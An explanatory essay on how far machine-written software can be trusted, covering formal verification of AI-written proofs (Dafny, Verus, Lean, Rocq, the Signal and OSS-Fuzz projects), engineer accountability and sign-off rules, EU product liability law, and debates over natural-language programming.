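Programmers can leave much of this reasoning to a tool. Dafny is a programming language with an automated verifier, and Verus is a similar verifier for Rust. The programmer writes the program and its precondition, postcondition and invariant. The tool turns each proof step into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which searches for a case in which the step would fail. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the step holds. For binary search, the programmer supplies the invariant and the shrinking quantity $hi - lo$, and the solver can check the two branches by itself.

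Dafny's developers acknowledge that users must often add assertions and invariants to guide the solver, and most programmers have never learned the logic this requires. Dafny's developers proposed a tool that uses language models to add these hints.

In a proof assistant, the author has to justify more of the steps than in an automated verifier, although automation can fill in some of them. The proofs are longer, but they can use any mathematics that people have formalized, and only the small kernel has to be right. With an automated verifier, users usually have to trust a large, complicated solver as well.

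De Moura also objects that a solver's bare pass or fail gives a model nothing to learn from, and that proofs often break when the solver changes or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. The first objection is too strong, because models have repaired Verus proofs over many rounds. The second matters more, especially for software that a team will keep changing for years. Automated verifiers are attractive mainly because they save human effort, and that advantage shrinks when models can write proofs with little human effort.

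### How well models write proofs

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well models write programs, specifications and proofs. They assembled 1,006 problems from programming contests, each with a plain-language description, a formal specification, a correct Rust program and a proof that Verus accepts. At least two experts reviewed each problem, and the team checked the specifications against deliberately wrong outputs.

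GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models, wrote a correct program for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%, but a valid proof for only 13.82%. When it had to produce all three from the description, it succeeded on 6.76%. This is close to the 7.7% we would expect if failures at the three tasks were unrelated, which is the product of the three separate rates.

The two weak scores have different consequences. A failed proof wastes computing time, but the checker rejects it, so nobody ships a program that relies on it. A wrong specification is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

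Models with low proof scores may still be able to do the work with more support. Xie and colleagues built most of the benchmark with an agent that ran on another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The agent had example proofs and repaired its own attempts, and a human expert stepped in if it failed for 20 minutes. The team dropped the problems that remained unsolved, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. Still, the way it was built suggests that results depend heavily on how much help and time a model gets.

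The benchmark also leaves out a lot of ordinary programming. Verus supports only part of Rust, so Xie and colleagues excluded problems that needed decimal arithmetic or complex data structures. The longest reference program has 334 lines, and the longest proof has 1,769.

Newer models have since written far longer proofs. Anthropic had Claude write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians expected to take years. Claude finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using about six billion output tokens, the word fragments a model produces. In the first attempts, the Claude agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others, so each agent could see what to prove next.

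Mathematicians had already agreed on exactly what the theorem says, and a separate tool confirmed that Claude's statement of it matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. A software team usually has no agreed statement to compare with. Still, the result shows that a team of agents can complete a long proof.

### Proofs about programs that people wrote

The largest software results of 2026 concern existing programs, mostly written by people. They are good evidence that models can write proofs about real code, but they don't show how often models write code that can be proved correct.

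In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported on 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project was already fuzzing. For each library, OSS-Fuzz has one or more test harnesses, which are short programs that feed the fuzzer's input into the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning these tests into proofs. A fuzzer runs a harness on as many inputs as time allows, whereas the proof covers every input up to a size limit.

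*Pre-QED* (2026), which appears to discuss the same project under the name OSS-Verify, gives the exact property. For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without violating memory safety or failing an assertion. This must hold for every operating system response and memory arrangement that the researchers' model allows. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

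Claude proved this property for 239 harnesses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and running on a model of Linux. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines of Rocq. One program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Since Rocq checks the proofs, people hardly need to read them.

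Reusing the harnesses meant that people no longer had to write a specification for each library, one of their most demanding tasks. But it also kept the main limitation of fuzzing. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing can satisfy the property, unless an assertion in the harness catches the mistake. *Pre-QED* also questions whether harnesses written for fuzzing are a good basis for verification.

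Even so, Claude found hundreds of errors in the libraries and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs could cause data to be written beyond the memory set aside for it. These bugs are probably the study's strongest evidence that proof adds something to testing, because years of testing, including extensive fuzzing, had missed them.

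Claude also proved a more demanding property, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This proof covers whether the code does what it should, as well as whether it crashes.

#### Signal's encryption

In November, Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the code library that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The protocol also protects messages on other services, including WhatsApp. Avoiding crashes is plainly not enough for such a library. DeepMind's system divides the work into four parts.

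1. An agent writes the specifications in Lean under human guidance.
2. A formal model describes what each instruction does on AArch64, a widely used family of processors.
3. A team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. Lean's kernel checks each proof against the approved specification, and the system accepts nothing that fails.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. This ratio gives the method its practical appeal, since experts can review 26,000 lines but could never review 6.5 million. The shorter announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million lines of proof.

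The proofs cover the exchange in which two people's devices first agree on a secret key, and the later steps that keep replacing it. The agents proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after an attacker has had temporary access. They also proved authentication, which stops an attacker from posing as one of the two people, and the secrecy of the initial exchange.

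Researchers had proved such properties of abstract protocols before, but a programmer can implement a sound protocol badly. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The agents found no new flaws in the parts they examined, which could mean either that the code is sound or that the specification is too weak to exclude real attacks. The researchers therefore ran the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), the system identified the vulnerabilities and showed that those versions could not pass verification. This makes the clean result on the current version much more persuasive. The same report says the project took four weeks, compared with 20 person-years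 for seL4, although the two projects proved different things.

The agents verified only a small program built around the library's one-to-one messaging, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proof did not cover group chats, the phone apps or key generation, as *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* points out, or attacks that use clues such as timing. It therefore does not address flaws like the one in de Moura's example, an encryption library that leaks its key through its running time.

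#### From machine code to operating systems

Both projects verified machine code instead of the source code that programmers write. This makes each proof much more detailed, but nobody has to trust the compiler, and one processor model can be used for programs in many languages. However, each family of processors needs its own model. A week after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. Leip combined current language models with expert guidance, and he believes the proof is the first of its kind to be published.

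*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which covers a small operating system kernel called xv6, offers a good comparison with seL4. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, somewhat fewer than seL4. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help write about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the seL4 proof. Much of that length may come from working at the hardware level. Machine-written proofs have become practical, even though they are often longer than those written by hand, because people no longer have to write or read every line.

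The researchers still planned the proof in detail and helped design its intermediate specifications. Together, their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the text of their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the processor model they had based the proof on.

An older proof can also serve as expert guidance. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. She wrote none of the proof herself, but she gave Claude a proof for a closely related stage to use as a template, and that proof had taken experts several months. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that proof writing could become fully automatic within a few years. By late 2026, agents could already search for long proofs alone,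 but people still supplied much of the plan and most of the judgement about what to prove.

Verifying a copy of a program is easier but gives a weaker guarantee. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents rewrite parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, line by line in Lean. They tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work and had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, by November. The proofs apply to the Lean copies, and the evidence that they also hold for the real Python comes from tests. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

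### Proofs about programs that models wrote

Kleppmann's proposal goes further than verifying old libraries. He wants people to state what a program should do and let a model write both the program and the proof. There are fewer examples of this, and the programs are smaller.

One example comes from Kim Morrison, an engineer at de Moura's own organisation, who had Claude convert the compression library zlib from C to Lean with minimal guidance. Claude wrote a readable version of the program, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. Claude had no special training or tools for proofs. The one-gigabyte limit is there only because it made the proof easier to finish, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably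 have removed it.

The theorem covers a property that matters greatly to users, who want their files back intact. But a program that never compressed anything could also satisfy it, so the existing tests remain important. Compression is also a favourable case for proof, because it has a clear published standard and the program does one thing at a time. De Moura accepts that a database or a system spread over many computers would be harder.

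The second example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for a subset of Python. As part of the Anthropic study, Claude wrote it in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the remaining differences were known edge cases. This comparison tests whether the formal description matches the Python that people use, which the proof cannot establish.

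How widely proof is used will depend on what it costs. *Pre-QED* says verification can't become as routine as fuzzing until, among other things, proofs take fewer tokens to generate. It also suggests reusing proofs for shared code, so that a widely used library needs verifying only once. De Moura wants to rebuild the foundations of modern software with proofs, starting with encryption, compression, databases and the code that reads files and messages. He argues that verified parts are also easier to combine. Two components that pass their own tests may still fail together, but if each is proved to meet a shared specification, one can prove that the combination works.

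For new software, someone still has to write the specification, and both men expect this to become the main work of engineers. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. The voucher shop's owner and a model could write twenty lines that price a basket one item at a time. The model could then write a much faster version for busy days and prove that the two always give the same total, so the owner would have to read only the twenty lines.

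## The case for a named, accountable engineer

Good checks let some mistakes through. Even if 99.8% of accepted programs are right, a company that merges 1,300 agent-written changes a week, as Stripe does, would still ship about three wrong ones. Proofs also leave gaps. The work on Signal, for example, did not cover timing attacks. People who advocate using code that no one has read therefore add that a named person should answer for any remaining mistakes.

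Willison gives a well-known version of this argument in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025). He is annoyed by engineers who have a model write a huge, untested change and leave their colleagues to find out whether it works. He thinks whoever submits a change should give reviewers evidence from both a manual test and an automated one. In the manual test, the engineer sets up the system, uses the new feature, confirms its effect and then tries to break it. The automated test should fail if the change is removed. For the shop's voucher, the engineer might post a recording of a €200 basket dropping to €180, along with a test that fails without the new code.

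Willison uses "proven" to mean demonstrated, not mathematically proved. He wants coding agents to test their own work in the same two ways, and his rule doesn't mention reading the code. But he insists that the engineer personally see the code work and be accountable for it, because "a computer can never be held accountable".

In *AI Is Writing More Code Than Humans Can Review*, Kohli (2026), who runs the testing company Sauce Labs, argues that a named engineer and checkable evidence are each of little use without the other. He gives the example of a bridge engineer, who signs the load calculations so that someone is responsible for them, though anyone can also redo them. His main example is Lovable, an AI coding platform. In March 2026 a researcher reported that apps on Lovable were leaking customer data. HackerOne, the service that handled such reports, closed this one as a duplicate, and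 the flaw stayed open for 48 days. When the researcher went public, Lovable denied the problem, then blamed its documentation, then blamed HackerOne.

Kohli proposes putting a name next to every commit. It's not clear that this would have helped, because Lovable's reporting service already had a report of the flaw and nobody acted on it. The company needed someone in charge of repairs, not necessarily the person who approved the code.

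### What accountability is supposed to do

People expect at least four things of accountability:

1. It gives someone a reason to check the software properly.
2. It settles who may stop a release.
3. It ensures that someone repairs what breaks.
4. It provides redress, such as compensation, for people the software harms.

A company can supply most of the repair and redress. The other two depend more on individual people.

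Take the reason to check. Suppose one more check on a release costs $c$. The release has a probability $q$ of containing a serious defect, the check would catch a share $d$ of such defects, and a defect that got through would do harm worth $H$. The check is worth doing if

$$c < q\,d\,H.$$

American courts have used a similar comparison to judge negligence since Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947. But the people who decide whether to run the check may bear only a share $b$ of the harm. In that case, they have a financial reason to run it only if $c < b\,q\,d\,H$.

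A check that costs €500 and catches half of serious defects prevents €1,000 of harm on average if the chance of a serious defect is 2% and each one does €100,000 of harm. A company that pays for all the harm should run the check. If its contracts leave customers with 80% of the harm, the check saves the company only €200, so the company has a reason to skip it. Liability strengthens the incentive to check by making the company pay for a larger share of the harm.

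An employee bears almost none of the company's losses from a release unless the employer makes them matter to the employee, for instance in decisions about promotion. Naming an engineer can therefore pass the company's incentive on to the person who makes the decision. But no engineer can lose more than they own, so a €10 million judgment is hardly more of a threat than a €1 million one. An engineer who bears the losses from a release but gets none of the profits may also block releases that are worth making.

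A failed test can automatically block a release, but a test can only reject software for a reason that somebody anticipated. A person may doubt the software for a reason no test covers, such as a supplier's warning that arrived that morning. An agent could raise the same doubt, but someone must still have the authority to stop the release, even when it is already late.

It is usually safer to rely on a company for repairs than on one engineer, because engineers change jobs and go on holiday. The company needs someone on call who can fix the program, with or without an agent's help. A volunteer project may have no company behind it, so it depends much more on individuals.

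Redress depends almost entirely on companies. Few programmers could compensate thousands of customers, but a company has more assets and can buy insurance. That insurance may be getting harder to buy. Kohli reports that since January the largest framework for American commercial policies has excluded harms tied to the output of generative AI.

### Rules that require a person

The Linux kernel's developers have one of the clearest written rules. At their 2025 Maintainers Summit, human accountability for every patch was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The developer Sasha Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it.

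Contributors to Linux add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. The line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It does not certify that the code works, so the policy separately requires the person who submits the change to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that looks for bugs should try to reproduce each one that isn't trivial, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not check. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

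This rule is stricter than Willison's because it requires a person to review the code. Nobody working as Martin did in July, or under StrongDM's ban on human review, could follow it. But a sign-off looks the same whether or not the contributor read the change, so the rule relies on contributors' honesty and on maintainers who can refuse their patches.

The version of *AI Coding Assistants* for Linux 7.0 also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the model. In July, Brauner (2026) submitted a patch, *coding-assistants*, that replaced the model's name with "LLM". He argued that naming models gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little useful information. Removing the name makes sense if the human contributor carries all the responsibility, but the name could still be useful for repair. If a model repeatedly made one kind of mistake, maintainers could use the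 name to find other changes made with that model.

#### The disputed rule at Amazon

In March 2026 the press reported a similar rule at Amazon, whose retail site had just had several severe outages, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The email reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

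Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Amazon may well have tightened its controls, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that the sign-off rule is in force.

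Amazon also says its systems let one team's mistake have a broader effect than it should have, a problem that a sign-off wouldn't fix. A second engineer's sign-off might have prevented the mistake, but limiting how far any mistake can spread would also help with those that both engineers miss.

#### Engineers' seals

Bridges and public buildings have had a stronger form of sign-off for much longer. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer seals the plans, and the authorities can refuse plans that lack a seal. The engineer can therefore stop a project by withholding the seal, and can lose their licence for misusing the seal.

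The details vary between states, but an engineer who stamps plans must generally have prepared them or been in "responsible charge" of the work. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control. Engineers don't have to repeat every calculation made by an assistant or a program, but they can't stamp a stranger's finished drawings. By analogy, an engineer might have a case for signing code they hadn't read if they wrote the specification, chose the checks and supervised the agents, but not if they saw only the finished program and its passed tests.

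Most programmers have no such licence. The American body that sets engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. A programmer who refuses to approve a release therefore usually depends on the employer's support.

#### Independence in aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sets stricter requirements the more harm a failure could do. The developer must meet some objectives "with independence", which for checking means that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, there are 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence. At Level D, where the consequences are minor, there are 26, two of them with independence.

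An author's willingness to take the blame is not enough, because someone who has misunderstood a requirement can misunderstand it again when checking the work, however much they stand to lose. An agent that writes both the code and its tests has the same weakness. If the same engineer directs one agent to write the code and another to check it, the check is hard to call independent, especially when both agents run on the same model.

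Under DO-178C, the independent second check can come from a tool instead of a person if the tool's check is equivalent to a person's. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests. A proof checker built by someone else could therefore be a better second check than a colleague who skims the code, at least for the properties in the specification.

### Whom courts can punish

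Seemann distinguishes errors that a company can put right from those it can't. A shop that applies a discount wrongly can apologise and refund the customer, but nobody can undo a fatal radiation overdose. For errors that can't be put right, he imagines a programmer telling a judge that the LLM wrote the bug. The judge replies that the programmer signed off on the release, and that a court can sentence a person but can't send an LLM to prison.

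His March 2026 post on the ploeh blog, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, had already explained why the blame would fall on the engineer. The company that made the model will say it never intended the model to be used without supervision. The manager will say that understanding the technical side was the engineer's job. The scapegoat is then usually someone near the bottom of the organisation.

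Seemann doesn't claim that this is fair. It gives engineers a reason to be careful about what they sign, but it can also put the blame on someone who had no real power to stop the release. A prison sentence also doesn't compensate the people the software harmed.

His example of an engineer who was sentenced is James Liang of Volkswagen. Liang helped develop software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. Researchers exposed the cars' higher emissions by measuring them on the road, much as a held-out scenario can expose a program that satisfies only its tests. In 2017 an American court sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

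Liang's case shows that working for a large company doesn't protect an engineer from prison. It is weak evidence about honest mistakes, because Liang knew what the software was for and had pleaded guilty to a conspiracy. To charge an engineer who approved a program in good faith and missed a bug, prosecutors would normally need a ground other than fraud, such as gross negligence after a death. Approving a radiation machine's software unread and almost untested might qualify, but missing a bug that misprices a shopping basket would not.

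In most civil claims, the victim can sue the employer for an employee's carelessness, so Seemann is right that an engineer's signature may matter in court. But he makes prison sound more likely to result from ordinary bugs than the Volkswagen case supports.

Regulators of self-driving cars assign responsibility differently. In June 2026 Denmark approved Tesla's driver-assistance system on the condition, as Seemann describes it, that the human behind the wheel remains ultimately responsible. In California, under rules that took effect in July, police can ticket the company that runs a driverless car, and the law treats the company as the driver. According to Kohli, the company has 72 hours to file a report, or 24 hours after a collision, and it can lose its fleet for repeated violations.

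Kohli cites the Californian rules in support of putting a name next to every commit, but those rules make a company responsible. They are also a closer comparison for unread code than Denmark's approach, because nobody is behind the wheel. Denmark's approach assumes that a person is watching and can intervene, and it doesn't settle whether an engineer can do the equivalent for code they have not read.

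### What European law requires of companies

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revised the European Union's law on defective products to include software. It defines the manufacturer as whoever develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under their own name. This is usually a company, though a self-employed programmer who sells an app also qualifies. An employee does not become the manufacturer by approving a release. The company behind the coding model is probably not the manufacturer either, because the model is not a component of the finished program.

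The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start one day later, and the EU corrected it in May. Each member state must write the rules into its own law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished and twelve with drafts. Where a state is late, a victim normally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, so the protection won't begin everywhere at once.

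A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Code is therefore not defective merely because nobody read it, and a company can't escape liability by showing that an engineer carefully reviewed every line.

Unread code could still make a company's defence harder. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it may struggle if nobody there understands the program. It can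 also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this is unlikely to work for a bug that any competent reader would have found.

The directive covers a narrower range of damage: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A family could claim if an app erased its photographs, but customers overcharged by a shop's program could not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Other laws may help them. Businesses can't claim for their own damage, and non-commercial open-source software is exempt.

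#### The duty to repair

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), also gives companies new duties to look after software once they have sold it. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. The Act would probably cover the shop's phone app, but it would not cover an ordinary shop website.

Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident, or of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that these duties also cover older products still on sale. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to assess a product's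 security risks, document its tests and handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use it if that is shorter.

Neither law requires an engineer to sign the software personally. The manufacturer must give users a single point of contact that is not limited to automated tools, so a chatbot alone is not enough. Duties like these might have helped Lovable's customers more than a name on each commit, because the duties continue after the person who approved the code has left.

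#### Software that nobody reviewed

A Stanford Law School analysis finds gaps in liability, disclosure and contracts when no person has reviewed a product's code. It uses StrongDM's security software as an example and raises the question of whether the three engineers, the model's provider or the company should be liable if that software fails. It concludes that no regulatory framework addresses this way of making software.

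That conclusion is too broad for Europe. The product liability directive can apply to agent-written software even though it doesn't mention agents, and an injured consumer would normally claim against the company that sold the software. But StrongDM's customers are organisations, so the directive wouldn't compensate them for their own losses, and they would depend mainly on their contracts. Stanford Law School points out that companies still sell AI-built products "AS IS", using much the same disclaimers as decades ago. In Europe, such a disclaimer can't defeat a consumer's claim under the directive, but it may still limit what a business can recover.

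Disclosure is a problem for both kinds of customer. A company could truthfully report that agents wrote its software and that the satisfaction score exceeded its target, but buyers and auditors have no standard for deciding whether the target was high enough. A court that ordered the company to hand over its test results would face the same difficulty.

Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller could offer a new kind of warranty, tied to its satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios it tested and the accuracy of its imitation services. Nobody had offered one when the school published its analysis. Insurers had no category for the risk, and investors would have seen the warranty as voluntarily taking on liability. But a seller that had to pay whenever its software fell short would have a strong financial reason to find out how well its scores predict failures.

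## The case for precise, deliberate construction by people

Tests, proofs and sign-offs let people accept a program without knowing how it works. Some programmers think reliability has to come from an earlier stage, when people work out exactly what they want and build a program they understand.

Advocates of precise, deliberate construction by people make three independent arguments. The first is that people need precise notation to notice their own mistakes. The second is that a language model, unlike a compiler, is not guaranteed to preserve the meaning of its input. The third is that people cannot safely change a program that nobody understands.

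### Notation that exposes mistakes

The classic defence of precise notation is *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in the late 1970s and numbered EWD667. Dijkstra thought formal symbols made programming manageable, while others hoped to spare programmers the effort of using them by building machines that took instructions in English or Dutch. A step in algebra has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude a lot of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that our native tongues feel natural because they make it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

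His evidence came from the history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that Europe moved ahead once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole had designed good symbols. That history is sweeping, but his observation that schoolchildren can now do what once took a genius is hard to dispute.

He also doubted that a machine that accepted instructions in English would save anyone work. Moving the boundary between person and machine changes how much the two have to communicate, and can leave both with more to do.

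Suppose the owner of the voucher shop writes that customers may combine a 10% voucher with a €5 voucher. The sentence leaves out which voucher applies first, and this is easy to miss in English. It becomes visible in code, because a programmer has to write either `total * 0.9 - 5` or `(total - 5) * 0.9`. A €200 basket costs €175 with the first formula and €175.50 with the second.

A coding agent also has to write one of those formulas, so its program is as precise as a handwritten one, and compilers and type checks still catch many kinds of errors in it. But the agent may choose a formula without mentioning it, and if nobody reads the code, the owner never learns that there was a choice. A human programmer might also choose without asking, but at least one person would have had the chance to notice the choice.

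### When prose costs more than code

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) give a mathematical version of the argument in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They start from the fact that people leave details out when they ask for something. The speaker may not care about a detail, as when the shop's owner asks for any reasonable colour scheme. Or they may care, but either expect the listener to work it out or discover their preference only when they see the result. An owner who never mentions expiry dates probably still wants the shop to refuse expired vouchers.

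Their theorem uses four quantities to compare the length, in bits, of a program's prose description with the length of its code.

- $H(Y)$ is the average information needed to single out the exact program $Y$ that the user has in mind.
- $\sigma$, the task specificity, is the least information the delivered program must share with $Y$ to be almost certainly acceptable. It is zero if any program would do, and $H(Y)$ if only one exact program would.
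- $R$, the redundancy, is the extra length of code beyond $H(Y)$.
- $\Delta$, the translation gap, is the extra length of prose that comes from using a language suited to every subject instead of this one. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of programs to that of natural language.

Code specifies the whole program however loose the request, so its expected length is $H(Y) + R$. Prose has to convey only $\sigma$ but incurs the translation gap, so its length is at least $\sigma + \Delta$. The two are equal at the crossover

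$$\sigma^* = H(Y) + R - \Delta.$$

Prose can be shorter than code only below $\sigma^*$. The table uses invented figures of $H(Y) = 1{,}000$, $R = 200$ and $\Delta = 500$, which put the crossover at 700.

| Task specificity ($\sigma$) | Minimum length of prose | Length of code |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 700 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 |

Wagner and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with pictures. A colour image of 250 by 250 pixels holds 1.5 million bits, so specifying any one such image in text would take about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

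The exact threshold is doubtful because the formula adds the whole translation gap, $\Delta$, however little the owner asks for. An owner who would accept any program could send a blank message, yet the formula gives that request a minimum length of $\Delta$. The comparison makes more sense when only one exact program will do. Prose then takes at least $H(Y) + \Delta$ and code takes $H(Y) + R$, so code is shorter if its redundancy, $R$, is smaller than the translation gap.

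Wagner and colleagues state that condition and expect it to hold. It may not hold for ordinary programming languages, because code is full of repetition. They also cite research that found English less redundant than some formal languages. If $R$ were 600 in the table, the crossover would be at 1,100, beyond the most exact request possible.

Users also rarely need one exact program. Many different programs charge the right price for every basket, and the owner doesn't mind which of them runs, so even a request that fixes every price can leave much of the program unspecified.

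Finally, the theorem is stated in bits and assumes a single request. Wagner and colleagues expect that in practice prose takes more effort than this because of trial and error, and code does too because people must learn a formal language. They think neither effect removes the crossover.

The theorem does support the modest conclusion that users have to state any wish that nobody could guess, and that this takes more words as their requirements become more exact. A better model can guess more of what users leave out, but it doesn't remove this need. The theorem doesn't show whether a real program, such as a shop's checkout, has passed the point where writing code takes less effort than describing it in prose. Wagner and colleagues reject the view that code generators do more harm than good, and recommend tools that let people mix prose and code.

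### Specifying by conversation

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts everything Dijkstra wrote about ambiguity and symbols, but he argues in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. Customers ask for something vague, and programmers fill in the gaps by using common sense and asking questions, such as whether a "daily average" means the mean or the median. With a language model, people can include the computer in that conversation. Brooker thinks people arrive at a specification through corrections, which critics mistake for failures because they imagine going from a messy request to a perfect program in a single step.

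This is a good description of how most software is made, and it weakens the one-request theorem considerably. But a conversation corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices. The shop's owner would have to see a checkout with both vouchers, and know the right total, to notice that the agent had subtracted the €5 too early. Brooker acknowledges that it may not be obvious when the current answer is wrong. He gives an example from Paxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, where an ambiguity in the published prose led programmers to write the same bug.

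For programs that need exact answers, he suggests returning to symbols or having the machine restate the rules for the user to confirm. Tools can also search the rules for contradictions and generate test cases for the user to judge. For example, an agent could ask the owner whether the €200 basket should cost €175 or €175.50. Anyone can answer that without knowing any notation, so Dijkstra was wrong if he thought that users themselves must write in symbols. Somebody still has to find the hidden choice, as he said, and here the agent must do it.

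Don Syme, who designed the programming language F#, goes further than Brooker. In *On Natural Language Programming* (2025), he argues that well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that matter to people, and he proposes replacing the supremacy of symbols with a supremacy of clarity. In *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), he compares prompting to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and the machine finds any solution that meets them. On this view, apparent ambiguity in a prompt is often useful generality, and skilled prompting means specifying less.

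That is right for the colour scheme, which the owner doesn't care about, but wrong for the order of the discounts if the owner would care once someone pointed it out. Clear writing doesn't solve this problem, because writers can only be clear about questions that have occurred to them.

### Compilers and prompts

Kleppmann compared model-written code that comes with a proof to a compiler's output. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, often says that English is the new programming language. If so, a language model might seem to be the new compiler even when its code comes without a proof, and that code might seem no more worth reading than a compiler's output.

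The comparison fails because a source program already has a definite meaning when the compiler receives it. The rules of the programming language fix what `total * 0.9 - 5` does, and the compiler's developers design it to produce machine code that does the same. Compilers do have bugs. *ForTress* (2026), a paper on translating Fortran to Python, mentions a tool that found many wrong translations in LLVM, the compiler framework Lattner created. But people can call those translations wrong only because the source has a meaning to compare them with. A prompt usually leaves much of the program's meaning unspecified, so the model has to supply it.

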